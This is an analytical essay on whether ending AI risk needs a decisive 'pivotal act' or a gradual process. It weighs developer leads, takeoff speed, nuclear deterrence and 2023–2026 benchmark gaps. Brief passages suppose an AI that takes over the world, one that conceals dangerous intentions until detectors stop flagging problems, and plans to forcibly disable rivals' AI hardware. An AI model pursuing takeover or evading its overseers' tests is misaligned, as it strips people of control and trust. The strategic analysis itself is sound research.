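# Lead size, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance: what decides between a decisive AI act and a gradual process

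## Decisive acts, gradual processes and the three conditions that decide between them

Advanced AI may become so powerful that a single careless or hostile developer could cause a global catastrophe. Some people who take this possibility seriously think that ending the danger will require a pivotal act, in which one actor, probably whoever has the best AI, uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Others expect a pivotal process, in which governments, companies and researchers make the world safer in many smaller steps until no single developer can do that much harm. Which of these is possible depends largely on how far ahead the leading developer is, how fast AI capabilities rise, and whether defense can keep pace with attack.

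### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build or release an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Ending this period is a separate problem from making one's own AI safe, because after the first developer builds a safe system, the next may still build an unsafe one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reached the idea by reasoning backward from the outcome it wanted. It argued that humanity should eventually work out what a good long-run future looks like, and that people who try to do this in a hurry will probably get it badly wrong. Humanity therefore needs a stable period with time to think, which can't begin until the acute risk has ended. MIRI thought the most likely way to end that risk was a new technology, developed with the help of an AI restricted to a small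 set of science and engineering tasks. The project building that AI would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI called this its mainline scenario but thought less probable routes deserved some effort too.

### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act here means a single deliberate action, by one actor or a small group, that ends or greatly reduces the danger from rival AI development. The usual example is an AI destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems.

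The original definition is wider. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the concept, covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Preventing the creation of hostile superintelligences is on its list of candidates, but so is a large enhancement of human intelligence. In one worked example, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years of thinking per calendar day. Nobody is safe yet at that point, since the researchers may still fail to make AI safe. They have stopped racing the rest of the world at equal speed, though, and that is enough to count. (Older texts can confuse a reader here: "pivotal" once covered catastrophes as well, and researchers had narrowed it to good events by late 2021.)

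Arbital defines "pivotal" narrowly because almost anything can look relevant to the fate of the world through a long enough chain of causes. For example, unemployed truck drivers might slow economic growth, which might make countries more hostile, which might make an arms race harder to prevent. The entry illustrates the distinction with a deck of cards in which red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for disastrous ones, and someone deals until an ace comes up. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

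*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes the common use of the term for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by a few years or decades. A commenter there added that a delay does count if someone has a plan for using the extra time to reach a lasting solution, so a six-year delay is enough if the plan takes six years. Without such a plan, wrecking every chip factory once only delays AGI by the time it takes to rebuild them.

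Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that a decisive act is necessary because GPUs are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, so weaker and weaker actors will become able to build a dangerous AI. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay that moment, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. Building a weak, harmless AI doesn't help either, because it does nothing to stop the next company from building a dangerous one. He concluded that someone has to do something very large with a powerful AI while few others have one. He also denied that a weak AI could do this, because any system able to stop every other project is dangerous by virtue of that ability.

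Yudkowsky uses burning the GPUs as a stand-in, a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and does not advocate doing it. The example lets him avoid naming real candidates, none of which people currently consider acceptable policy. His argument also requires the act to happen while the number of actors with AGI is "few or one", a period that exists only if there is a lead.

### Pivotal processes

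A pivotal process consists of many actions by many people and institutions that together reach the same result as a pivotal act. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) with a deliberately simplified example, an "AI immune system". The whole internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices stands ready to disable, by electromagnetic pulse, any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each supplied a part, with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions, it would be a pivotal process. The two reach the same end state and differ only in who acts and how.

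Critch's case for processes begins with the harm a laboratory does by merely intending a decisive act. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues that such a laboratory has to hire people willing to sabotage or threaten competitors. These people will get along badly with outside institutions and, as the team grows, start to distrust one another. Rivals will learn of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and physical safety, and race harder. If the laboratory builds a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressed to use it before someone can stop them. Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but objects to AI developers planning to build that capability themselves. Critch thinks they don't need to, because a company can demonstrate alarming abilities to influential outsiders before AGI arrives, and the outsiders can then help to regulate.

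A commenter under that post thought the disagreement lay in this last step. Most advocates of pivotal acts, the commenter wrote, would happily leave the job to the United Nations if they believed anyone could persuade it to care, but "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Under Critch's later post, Yudkowsky raised a related objection, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. A process can sound gentler than an act only because nobody has spelled out its coercive parts. This is a fair criticism of the immune system example, which Critch admits needs far more detail. It doesn't weaken the argument about intentions, because a laboratory's plans would cause fear and racing whether or not anyone had a finished alternative.

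The two routes are also less distinct than their names suggest. Another commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* wrote that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa, and that any realistic plan needs some of both. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime as a borderline case. MIRI's 2017 scenario relied on one well-prepared project, but the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists promoting cooperation as a priority. A halt that many states agreed to and enforced together would be a process by Critch's definition.

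### Lead, capability gap and takeoff

A lead is the time, in days or months, that a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment. The same lead can produce a small or a large gap depending on how fast capability grows, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and that the follower retraces the leader's path *L* months behind. The leader's AI then scores 2^(*L*/*d*) times as high as the follower's. With a six-month lead, that ratio is about 1.4 if capability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month.

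Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. A takeoff is continuous if each level of capability is preceded by a slightly lower one, however fast the rise. Speed and continuity are separate properties, and many arguments go wrong by using "gradual" for both. A capability that doubled every day for ten days would grow about a thousandfold along a smooth curve, before most parliaments could schedule a debate. Progress that stalled for ten years, leapt tenfold overnight and stalled for another ten would be discontinuous, even though capability stayed flat for almost the whole period.

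The confusion matters because one popular argument against any single project pulling ahead infers from continuity that rivals will stay close, and smooth growth alone does not ensure that. As Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased the argument, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, so AI should resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many projects that trade with and steal from one another. On this view, the frontrunner will always have rivals only slightly less powerful than itself, and coalitions of them will offset its advantage. In the example above, however, the curve is smooth throughout, and a follower one month behind the leader would begin its ten days long after the leader had finished. The argument also needs the premise that leads are short compared with the takeoff, or that trade and theft keep them so.

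### Offense–defense balance

The offense–defense balance is how much defenders must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. If every million dollars of attack takes ten million to counter, the balance favors attack. The ratio differs from one kind of attack to another. It bears directly on the choice between act and process because the case for a pivotal act assumes that the world cannot live alongside a dangerous AI in someone else's hands.

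A reader of Critch's first post questioned that assumption, in a comment the reader later stopped endorsing. The reader asked whether the owners of a safe first general AI could leave other projects running and protect people instead. They could deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, promise to shut down any AI that attacked people, or help rivals strike bargains. In a follow-up, the reader conceded that attack probably has the advantage by default, but argued that deterrence and cooperation can still work, and that a leader who keeps growing can defend even when defense takes more resources than attack. The reader also recognized that safety work takes time and money, so a careful leader may lose its lead to a careless rival, and with it the surplus resources used to defend everyone.

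### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines it as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The term has spread well beyond philosophy. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that learning it made Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand.

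A decisive strategic advantage is relative to everyone else's strength. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because a ruler may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. In a discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, participants considered the American atomic monopoly after 1945. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

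Stopping rival AI projects may take much less power than dominating the world, because the actor only has to disable certain chips, data centers or research programs and keep them disabled. It doesn't have to defeat armies, govern populations or outproduce the world economy. A participant in the same discussion made a similar point about Bostrom's term, arguing that a project need not control half of the world's output if it picks a narrow enough part of the world to be superior in. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more doubtful. He expected that others would seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force before it could begin taking theirs, unless the firm's abilities had jumped rapidly and unexpectedly.

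That objection limits how far the required advantage can shrink. A state whose data centers have just burned may retaliate, and an actor that has to survive the retaliation and then police the world's chip supply for decades needs something close to the power Bostrom described. How much less than a decisive strategic advantage is enough depends on how long the effect has to last and who the target is.

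### What each route requires

A decisive act needs a lead long enough for the leader to prepare it and carry it out before a follower can build something dangerous or block the attempt. Preparation includes any work needed to make the leader's own AI trustworthy enough for the job. A fast takeoff helps by turning a given lead into a larger capability gap, but preparations that run at human speed take just as long.

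A gradual process needs defenses that hold while legislatures, regulators, treaty negotiators and the people who maintain old software do their slower work. Dangerous abilities may be spreading in the meantime. Some attacks can succeed, as long as none grows into a global catastrophe. A fast takeoff makes a gradual process harder because institutions have fewer months to do the same work.

A decisive act and a gradual process have different requirements, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Both fail if several developers are within weeks of each other and a cheap attack can overwhelm any affordable defense. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suspected that many supporters of pivotal acts already think they are unlikely to succeed, but consider regulation even less likely to. Both routes can also be feasible, when one developer is years ahead and defense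 is cheap. An act would then be hard to justify, and Critch's warning about how the mere intention affects rivals would matter most, because that intention could spoil a working alternative.

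## How much lead time a decisive act would need

A decisive act is possible only if the leader can finish every step of it before a follower catches up. If the steps happen one after another, that means

*L* > *T* + *P* + *B* + *E*

with every term in months:

- *L* is the usable lead, which runs from the moment the leader has an AI capable of the act until a follower can either build a dangerous AI or block the attempt.
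- *T* is the time it takes to make the leader's AI trustworthy enough for this particular job.
- *P* is the time it takes to choose a plan and win over the people whose consent it needs.
- *B* is the time it takes to build, buy or move into place whatever the plan requires.
- *E* is the time between starting the act and the point where rivals can no longer undo it.

The usable lead can be shorter than the lead people usually talk about. Suppose a follower is nine months behind at every level of capability, and the leader needs two months to get from an AI that is merely dangerous to one that could carry out the act. The follower will then have a dangerous AI seven months after the leader is ready to start, so *L* is seven months rather than nine. Theft can also reduce *L* to almost nothing overnight.

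The leader also has to decide without knowing *L*. If it believes its lead is between six and twelve months, and running out of time halfway would start a war without achieving its aim, the steps have to fit into six months.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a leader has nine usable months before a follower catches up. It needs four months to make its AI trustworthy, two to plan, and five to build what the plan requires and put it into effect. The total is eleven months, so the follower catches up two months before the leader finishes.

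A powerful AI could shorten some of this work. For each step, the table separates the thinking and software, which AI can speed up, from the rest, which it can't easily speed up.

| Step | Months | Thinking and software | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the AI trustworthy (*T*) | 4 | 2 | 2 (running tests) |
| Plan (*P*) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 (persuading people) |
| Build and position (*B*) | 4 | 1 | 3 (manufacture, transport) |
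| Take effect (*E*) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

If AI makes the thinking and software *s* times as fast, the total becomes 4.5/*s* + 6.5 months. Doubling the speed brings it to 8.75 months, just under nine months, and a tenfold speed-up brings it to about seven. Even if the thinking and software took no time, the plan would still take six and a half months, so a leader with a six-month lead couldn't carry it out.

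Each item in the last column is slow for its own reason. An AI can write a test in seconds, but a test of how a system behaves over three months of use takes three months. Factories need machines and materials, and goods take time to ship. A president or an allied government may take weeks to believe what an AI developer tells them, and more weeks to agree. AI may eventually help with all of these, for example through robots, but a developer that has just built its first sufficiently capable system won't have the robots yet. An act that needed only software would avoid most of *B*, but it would still need time for testing and persuasion.

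The leader could also run some steps at the same time. If it plans while it is still making the AI trustworthy, the original total falls from eleven months to nine, which leaves no margin. Overlap also adds risk, because the team may be ordering equipment for a plan that an untrustworthy AI helped to write. The follower has AI too, and *L* shrinks if the follower's research speeds up while the leader is still completing these steps.

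The lead time an actor needs depends on how much harm it will accept. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that an AI trying to take over the world would need more sophisticated abilities if it cared about the people living in it, because it would have to avoid the most destructive methods. It would also need the means to rebuild anything it destroyed and still depended on, such as power plants. Likewise, a human-run project that wants to stop its rivals without killing anyone has fewer plans to choose from, and the remaining ones are likely to take longer to prepare. Sotala also thought that a small edge in one crucial skill might be enough where attack is easier than defense, but even then the actor would need time to test, build and persuade.

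### Making the system trustworthy enough

*T* is the hardest term to estimate, and it could use up the whole lead. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from July 2017, describes a hypothetical group whose AI could be rapidly improving itself within a year if the group ignored safety. It then lists discoveries that would force the group to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

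The group might want an alarm that goes off when the AI thinks about something forbidden, but find that the AI's thoughts are spread across too many interacting parts for anyone to collect. It might forbid the AI to reason about deceiving people, and find that the AI can no longer ask its programmers useful questions. Late in the work, it might learn that outsiders can easily trick or blackmail the AI, a flaw that takes many months to fix. Or the chosen plan might turn out to require reasoning that is too dangerous to allow, such as detailed modeling of human psychology. The group would then have to pick another plan and redesign the AI for it, so a problem with *T* would also restart *P*.

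An introduction to the list concludes that a safety-conscious group needs more than a year of lead, plus enough secrecy to keep it. That figure is a judgment, not a measurement. The list's author later called the list narrow and said it was the first things that came to mind on one day. Parts of it are now out of date. For example, one worry was that programmers could give an AI a goal only through huge amounts of reward data, but people now give language models goals in ordinary English. Checking that the model is pursuing the goal is still difficult.

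Another of its warnings, which has held up better, is that if a team keeps removing symptoms without finding their cause, its detectors will eventually stop finding problems, even though the AI may be no safer than before. So *T* ends only when the AI passes every test and the team has good reason to think those tests would have caught the problem. The author later took the bleaker view that a team might be able to see that its AI intends to kill everyone and have no idea how to change that, in which case no lead is long enough.

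Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out plans that give a careful developer more or less time depending on how much political will exists. Strong international cooperation could provide ten years for safety work, and the US government acting alone could secure one to three. A leading company relying on its own lead would have two to nine months. The company would use that time to make its AIs safe enough to take over the work, and even so the handover may be "janky". That leaves no time to plan, build and carry out an act against everybody else. If a safety-conscious group needs more than a year, as the introduction to the brainstorm list concludes, a company on its own would need a longer lead than any in Greenblatt's range.

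### The time an act must buy

If a successful act holds rivals back for *D* years, and the intended permanent solution to the danger takes *R* years, then *D* must be at least *R*. Otherwise the same race resumes, probably with less trust than before.

A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* proposed delaying AGI by ten years and using the time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people want. The commenter expected this to be much easier once researchers could study a real AGI, but still to take longer than the roughly six-month lead OpenAI then seemed to have. If six months were enough to solve alignment completely, and the solution were easy to use, the leader could solve it and share the solution without a decisive act. An act makes sense only if an AI can become trustworthy enough for one limited job within the lead, while the full problem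 takes far longer. Someone who thinks the limited job is nearly as hard as the full problem should expect the act to fail for lack of time.

Recent proposals for slowing AI down give an idea of how large *R* might be. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, about fourteen years from the proposal. Greenblatt's most cooperative plan allows ten years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states hold off on building superintelligence until they can develop it safely, which could take decades. These plans rely on agreement rather than one actor's decisive act, but the research takes just as long either way. More researchers would speed up only the parts they can divide among themselves, not a chain of results in which each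 depends on the one before.

So a leader that is months ahead has to delay its rivals by a decade or more. A single round of destruction would delay them only until they rebuilt, so the leader would probably need a lasting system of monitoring and enforcement. It would have to keep that system running for all of *R*, against opponents who know about it and have years to look for a way around it.

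Even perfect enforcement might provide less time than it seems to. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* describes a group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence who build a limited AI. This AI copies their minds into software and permanently removes all danger from rival projects. The group then has unlimited time to decide what a much more powerful AI should aim for. But the most recently enhanced members discover that the enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude the changed members. Those members therefore have a reason to push for launching the powerful AI at once, with a goal nobody has examined properly, and they may be the most persuasive people in the group.

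That scenario is deliberately far-fetched, since it grants the group every other advantage to isolate the pressure from inside. The post also describes a version closer to ordinary politics, in which a large population controls the limited AI and needs a two-thirds majority to launch its successor. One side has the votes today but is losing supporters every year, so it may launch while it still can. The post doesn't estimate how likely either scenario is. The second requires only a decision that nobody can reverse and a majority that is shrinking, as majorities often do.

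Haste would be dangerous because a bad goal can look good for a long time. The post's example is a published proposal for combining everyone's wishes into one goal for an AI. For years, no one noticed that the proposal gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others. An actor planning a decisive act would therefore have to arrange beforehand who decides what happens next and how, which adds to *P*.

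### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first nuclear weapon on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. For just over 49 months, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The war had also left it relatively unscathed, while continental Europe was in ruins, Britain was close to a financial crisis and the Soviet Union faced enormous reconstruction (Battle 2026, *Atomic Cowboys*). Yet the United States never gained control over the Soviet Union.

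Much of the explanation is *B*. In September 1945, when there was material for one or two more bombs, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, replied that the number was "excessive" and that the bombs would probably prove more destructive to buildings than the request assumed (Groves 1945). But the arsenal stayed far below even the lower figure for years. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, estimates that the United States had parts for perhaps seven bombs in mid-1947, parts for about 25 a year later, and at least 300 complete weapons by mid-1950. Such estimates are rough, but on any of them the United States reached 123 bombs at about the time its monopoly ended, so building the minimum its own air force had asked for took roughly the entire lead.

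The bombs were also hard to use. Each weighed more than five tons, and a trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one. Bombers would have had to carry them deep into the Soviet Union, and the B-29s and B-36s were slower than the new jet fighters.

Another part of the explanation is that American leaders did not want to launch a surprise nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025 for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Because the United States had too few bombs and too little willingness to use them, we can't tell from this case how much either constraint alone would have held it back.

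The American nuclear monopoly also did not bring the political influence that President Truman expected. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Stalin took the bombing of Japan as an act against the Soviet Union and reacted with hostility. A visible lead can make a rival less willing to give way well before the leading side is strong enough to force it to.

Only part of this carries over to AI. A country that has invented a bomb still has to manufacture each one, and the American arsenal didn't peak until 1967, at 31,255 warheads according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). A developer that has trained an AI can run as many copies as its chips allow on the same day. The nuclear case therefore seems to greatly overstate *B* for the thinking and software in an act, but anything physical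 that the AI has to have built could still take a long time. Kokotajlo has argued from history that faster progress makes a given lead worth more. If so, four years in the 1940s would also be a poor guide to four years of AI development.

The case also involves a harder task than most pivotal acts do, because controlling a country takes more power than stopping one of its programs. Stopping the Soviet bomb project would have meant finding and disabling a small number of sites, and doing so again whenever the Soviet Union rebuilt them. The United States didn't try this, so nobody knows whether four years and a few dozen bombs would have been enough.

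### Rivals with surviving nuclear forces

A leader today would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, told 80,000 Hours that this limits what even a very large AI lead can achieve. As long as a state has a second-strike capability, meaning it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own, there is a limit to how far a stronger rival can coerce it on anything it considers vital. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic strength of North Korea. Yet the richer side can't dictate to Russia or North Korea on the issues they care about most.

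Their argument applies to pivotal acts only if a state would risk nuclear war over its AI program. Winter-Levy's examples of vital interests are territory and the survival of the regime. A government that regards AI as the key to both might well threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centers. One that sees AI mainly as an industry probably wouldn't, and the threat would be hard to believe if it did. Winter-Levy also said that political leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, but have little idea how bad life would be if another state won the AI race. That uncertainty could restrain the state under attack as well as the attacker. The state leading in AI would have to guess whether its rival would retaliate, and could lose several cities if it guessed wrong.

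Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it would be extremely hard for the leader to remove the threat of retaliation first, because destroying most of a rival's weapons isn't enough. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Military planners disagree about how much a partial success is worth. Many academics think a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be so devastating that destroying the other nine-tenths wouldn't matter, while US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On the US view, an AI lead becomes useful sooner, but the leader would still have to accept the loss of two cities to stop a rival's AI project.

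The same argument implies that several terms of the budget are longer. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so a president would have to trust an AI's claim to have found every weapon and identified every decoy, which makes *T* very important. Armed forces also take a long time to test new technology, rewrite their doctrine and reorganize, even if the technology arrives suddenly. Meanwhile the defenders can respond, often with simple measures that don't require advanced AI, such as using decoys or moving their launchers more.

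Winter-Levy mainly compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage arrives before they adapt, the leader has a window in which it could act. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could open such a window, especially if the advance lay in analyzing intelligence the leader already collects, because rivals might not notice. Rivals would see large numbers of new weapons or sensors, which would give them time to adapt.

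In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is less confident that nuclear forces will stay safe. Pimpale argues that they have survived because threatening them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If AI did most of the engineering, the cost of military hardware could fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In missile defense, a defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the spending contest, but would win it if interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million.

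The illustration assumes that the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The forecast is for a tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and administration made up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall two- or threefold, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale has some evidence that it could, since a device that satellites use to determine their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

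Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs don't fall. This is a strong assumption, because a follower nine months behind would get the same cheap engineering nine months later, while satellites and missile defenses on this scale take years to build. The follower could use those years to strengthen its own forces at the new low prices. Pimpale's scenario therefore needs a lead of several years, or a follower with too few chips to use what it has learned.

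The rival is also unlikely to wait. Pimpale expects a state that sees its deterrent weakening to consider building more weapons, seeking a treaty, or disrupting the leader's AI development through its supply chain or through sabotage. More weapons may cost the laggard more than they cost the leader to counter. A treaty would be hard to reach because the leader has little reason to sign away its advantage. Disruption works only before the leader has trained the systems that give it the advantage. A reader of the article added that states may make their forces quicker to launch as soon as they believe a rival might one day be able to disarm them. On that view, a leader that starts building something visible can expect its rivals to respond during *B*, long before the act begins.

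## How large the leads between AI developers have been since 2023

Which lead matters depends on who would carry out a decisive act. A single American company would have to stay ahead of the other American companies, and in autumn 2026 the top three were often within a few points of one another on public tests. The US government, if it could direct all three, would mainly have to stay ahead of China, which was roughly five to eight months behind on the broadest tests. Either would also want to finish before open-weight models, which anyone can download, gained the same abilities. The leading open-weight models have usually come out two to six months after the closed models they match.

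These figures describe released products. The real leads may be longer, because companies use their best models internally before selling them, or shorter, because knowledge leaks.

### Measuring a lead in days

The usual way to measure a lead is to find the first day on which a leader's model scored at least as high as the follower's newest model. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for major open-weight releases from May 2024 to December 2026. The scores came from the Progress Index, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis places old and new models on one scale. Raschka counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score.

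The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, depends on which end date is used. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026. Moonshot launched it on October 23 but held back the weights until November 4 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The lag was therefore 52 days for customers who used Moonshot's own service and 64 days for people who wanted their own copy. Measured up to December 3, it was 93 days, because no open-weight model had scored higher by then. A lag measured up to the current date grows by one day every day until a follower releases a better model, and then it drops all at once.

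It also looks backward. The lead that a decisive act needs looks forward, to when the follower will reach the level the leader has today. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates the two. They are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. If the leader gains *g* points a year and the follower gains *f*, then

forward-looking lead = backward-looking lag × *g*/*f*

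scaling01 fitted trend lines in July 2026 and found Anthropic gaining about 25 points a year and Moonshot about 14. At those rates, a backward-looking lag of five months means a forward-looking lead of about nine. But the figure of 25 relies on an estimated score for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Without that model Anthropic's rate is 18 and the lead is about six and a half months.

The same trend lines projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around December 23, 2026. About two months before that date, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated almost as highly as Mythos Preview. This isn't a clean test of the forecast because it used a different index, but it is a reason not to rely on the longer estimates.

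### Why estimates for the same model disagree

Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. Its lag ranged from almost nothing to more than seven months, depending on the test.

| Test | How far behind Kimi K3 was |
|---|---|
| 35 benchmarks chosen by Moonshot | Roughly level: it beat a week-old OpenAI model on 19 of them |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 1.5 months |
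| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, counted from the release of the weights | 95 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary score | About 5 months |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | More than 7 months |

The Progress Index figure comes from Raschka and the others from scaling01. Moonshot's own list of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) had 24 entries on vision or working as an agent, and none on computer security, biology or serious mathematics. The Intelligence Index at the time gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considered a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability.

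The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates how hard each benchmark is along with how able each model is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simple version of the same idea. In its version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and a computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Hard tasks then tell strong models apart, and models don't all have to take the same tests. The price is a wide margin of error. Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's published scores, OpenAI had passed the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in April 2026. The five-month lag could therefore be anything from just under three months to seven.

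Developers also train their models toward well-known tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and found it about eight months behind the US frontier. On the benchmarks its developer chose to report, it looked about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and some were not public. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics contest, against 100% for the best American model, but 44% against 78% on a private test of porting software between programming languages. CAISI reproduced the developer's result on one public benchmark, so the discrepancy most likely comes from DeepSeek selecting favorable benchmarks and tuning its model to them, rather than from false reporting.

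Changing the tests can widen the measured gap between models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index on October 27, it gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Some of that increase may be because the new tests are harder and leave more room for top scores to differ, but a trailing developer that had tuned its models to public tests would also fall further behind on the new index.

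None of these measures takes much account of cost. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the new index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of the higher score at about an eighth of that cost. If two developers have equal scores but one can afford to run ten times as many copies, that developer is the stronger one. A developer would want a great many copies to redesign its own AI or plan a large operation.

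### Closed and open-weight models

Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

These numbers show no clear trend. Ergo's long lag means that the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. It doesn't mean that open-weight models as a whole fell back in December, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher.

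Other estimates fall in the same range. Epoch AI first put the average lag at three months and later found an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla fitted a curve to time horizons, which measure how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. Its estimate is slightly larger than Epoch AI's, though one might expect it to find a small gap because it campaigns for open models and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy.

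*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, argues that it is a mistake to measure the whole period with one set of benchmarks. A benchmark is designed to separate the models of its day, and it stops doing so once nearly all models get full marks. In 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 became the first open model to get near the frontier, the standard tests were trivia, school word problems and single-function programs. The SemiAnalysis team therefore ran separate tests for three eras: early scaling, reasoning models and agents.

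The paper describes the same cycle in each era. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. In each new era, open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before. Three eras give only two such comparisons, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

This is consistent with Raschka's flat series because the two measure different things. Raschka measures how old a follower's abilities are when it releases a model. The SemiAnalysis team measures how long a new kind of ability stays exclusive, which is closer to what a decisive act depends on. An actor would most likely move just after a breakthrough, when its lead was widest, and an average over the whole cycle understates the lead at that moment. Epoch's method answers part of the objection because it can link old and new tests through models evaluated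 on both. But a single score can't show that a model writes excellent web pages and poor proofs.

### The United States and China

Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts judged the United States to be three or more years ahead of China. The measured lags have all been shorter. Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI's trend line in spring 2026 showed a lag of about eight months, and scaling01's in July showed about six.

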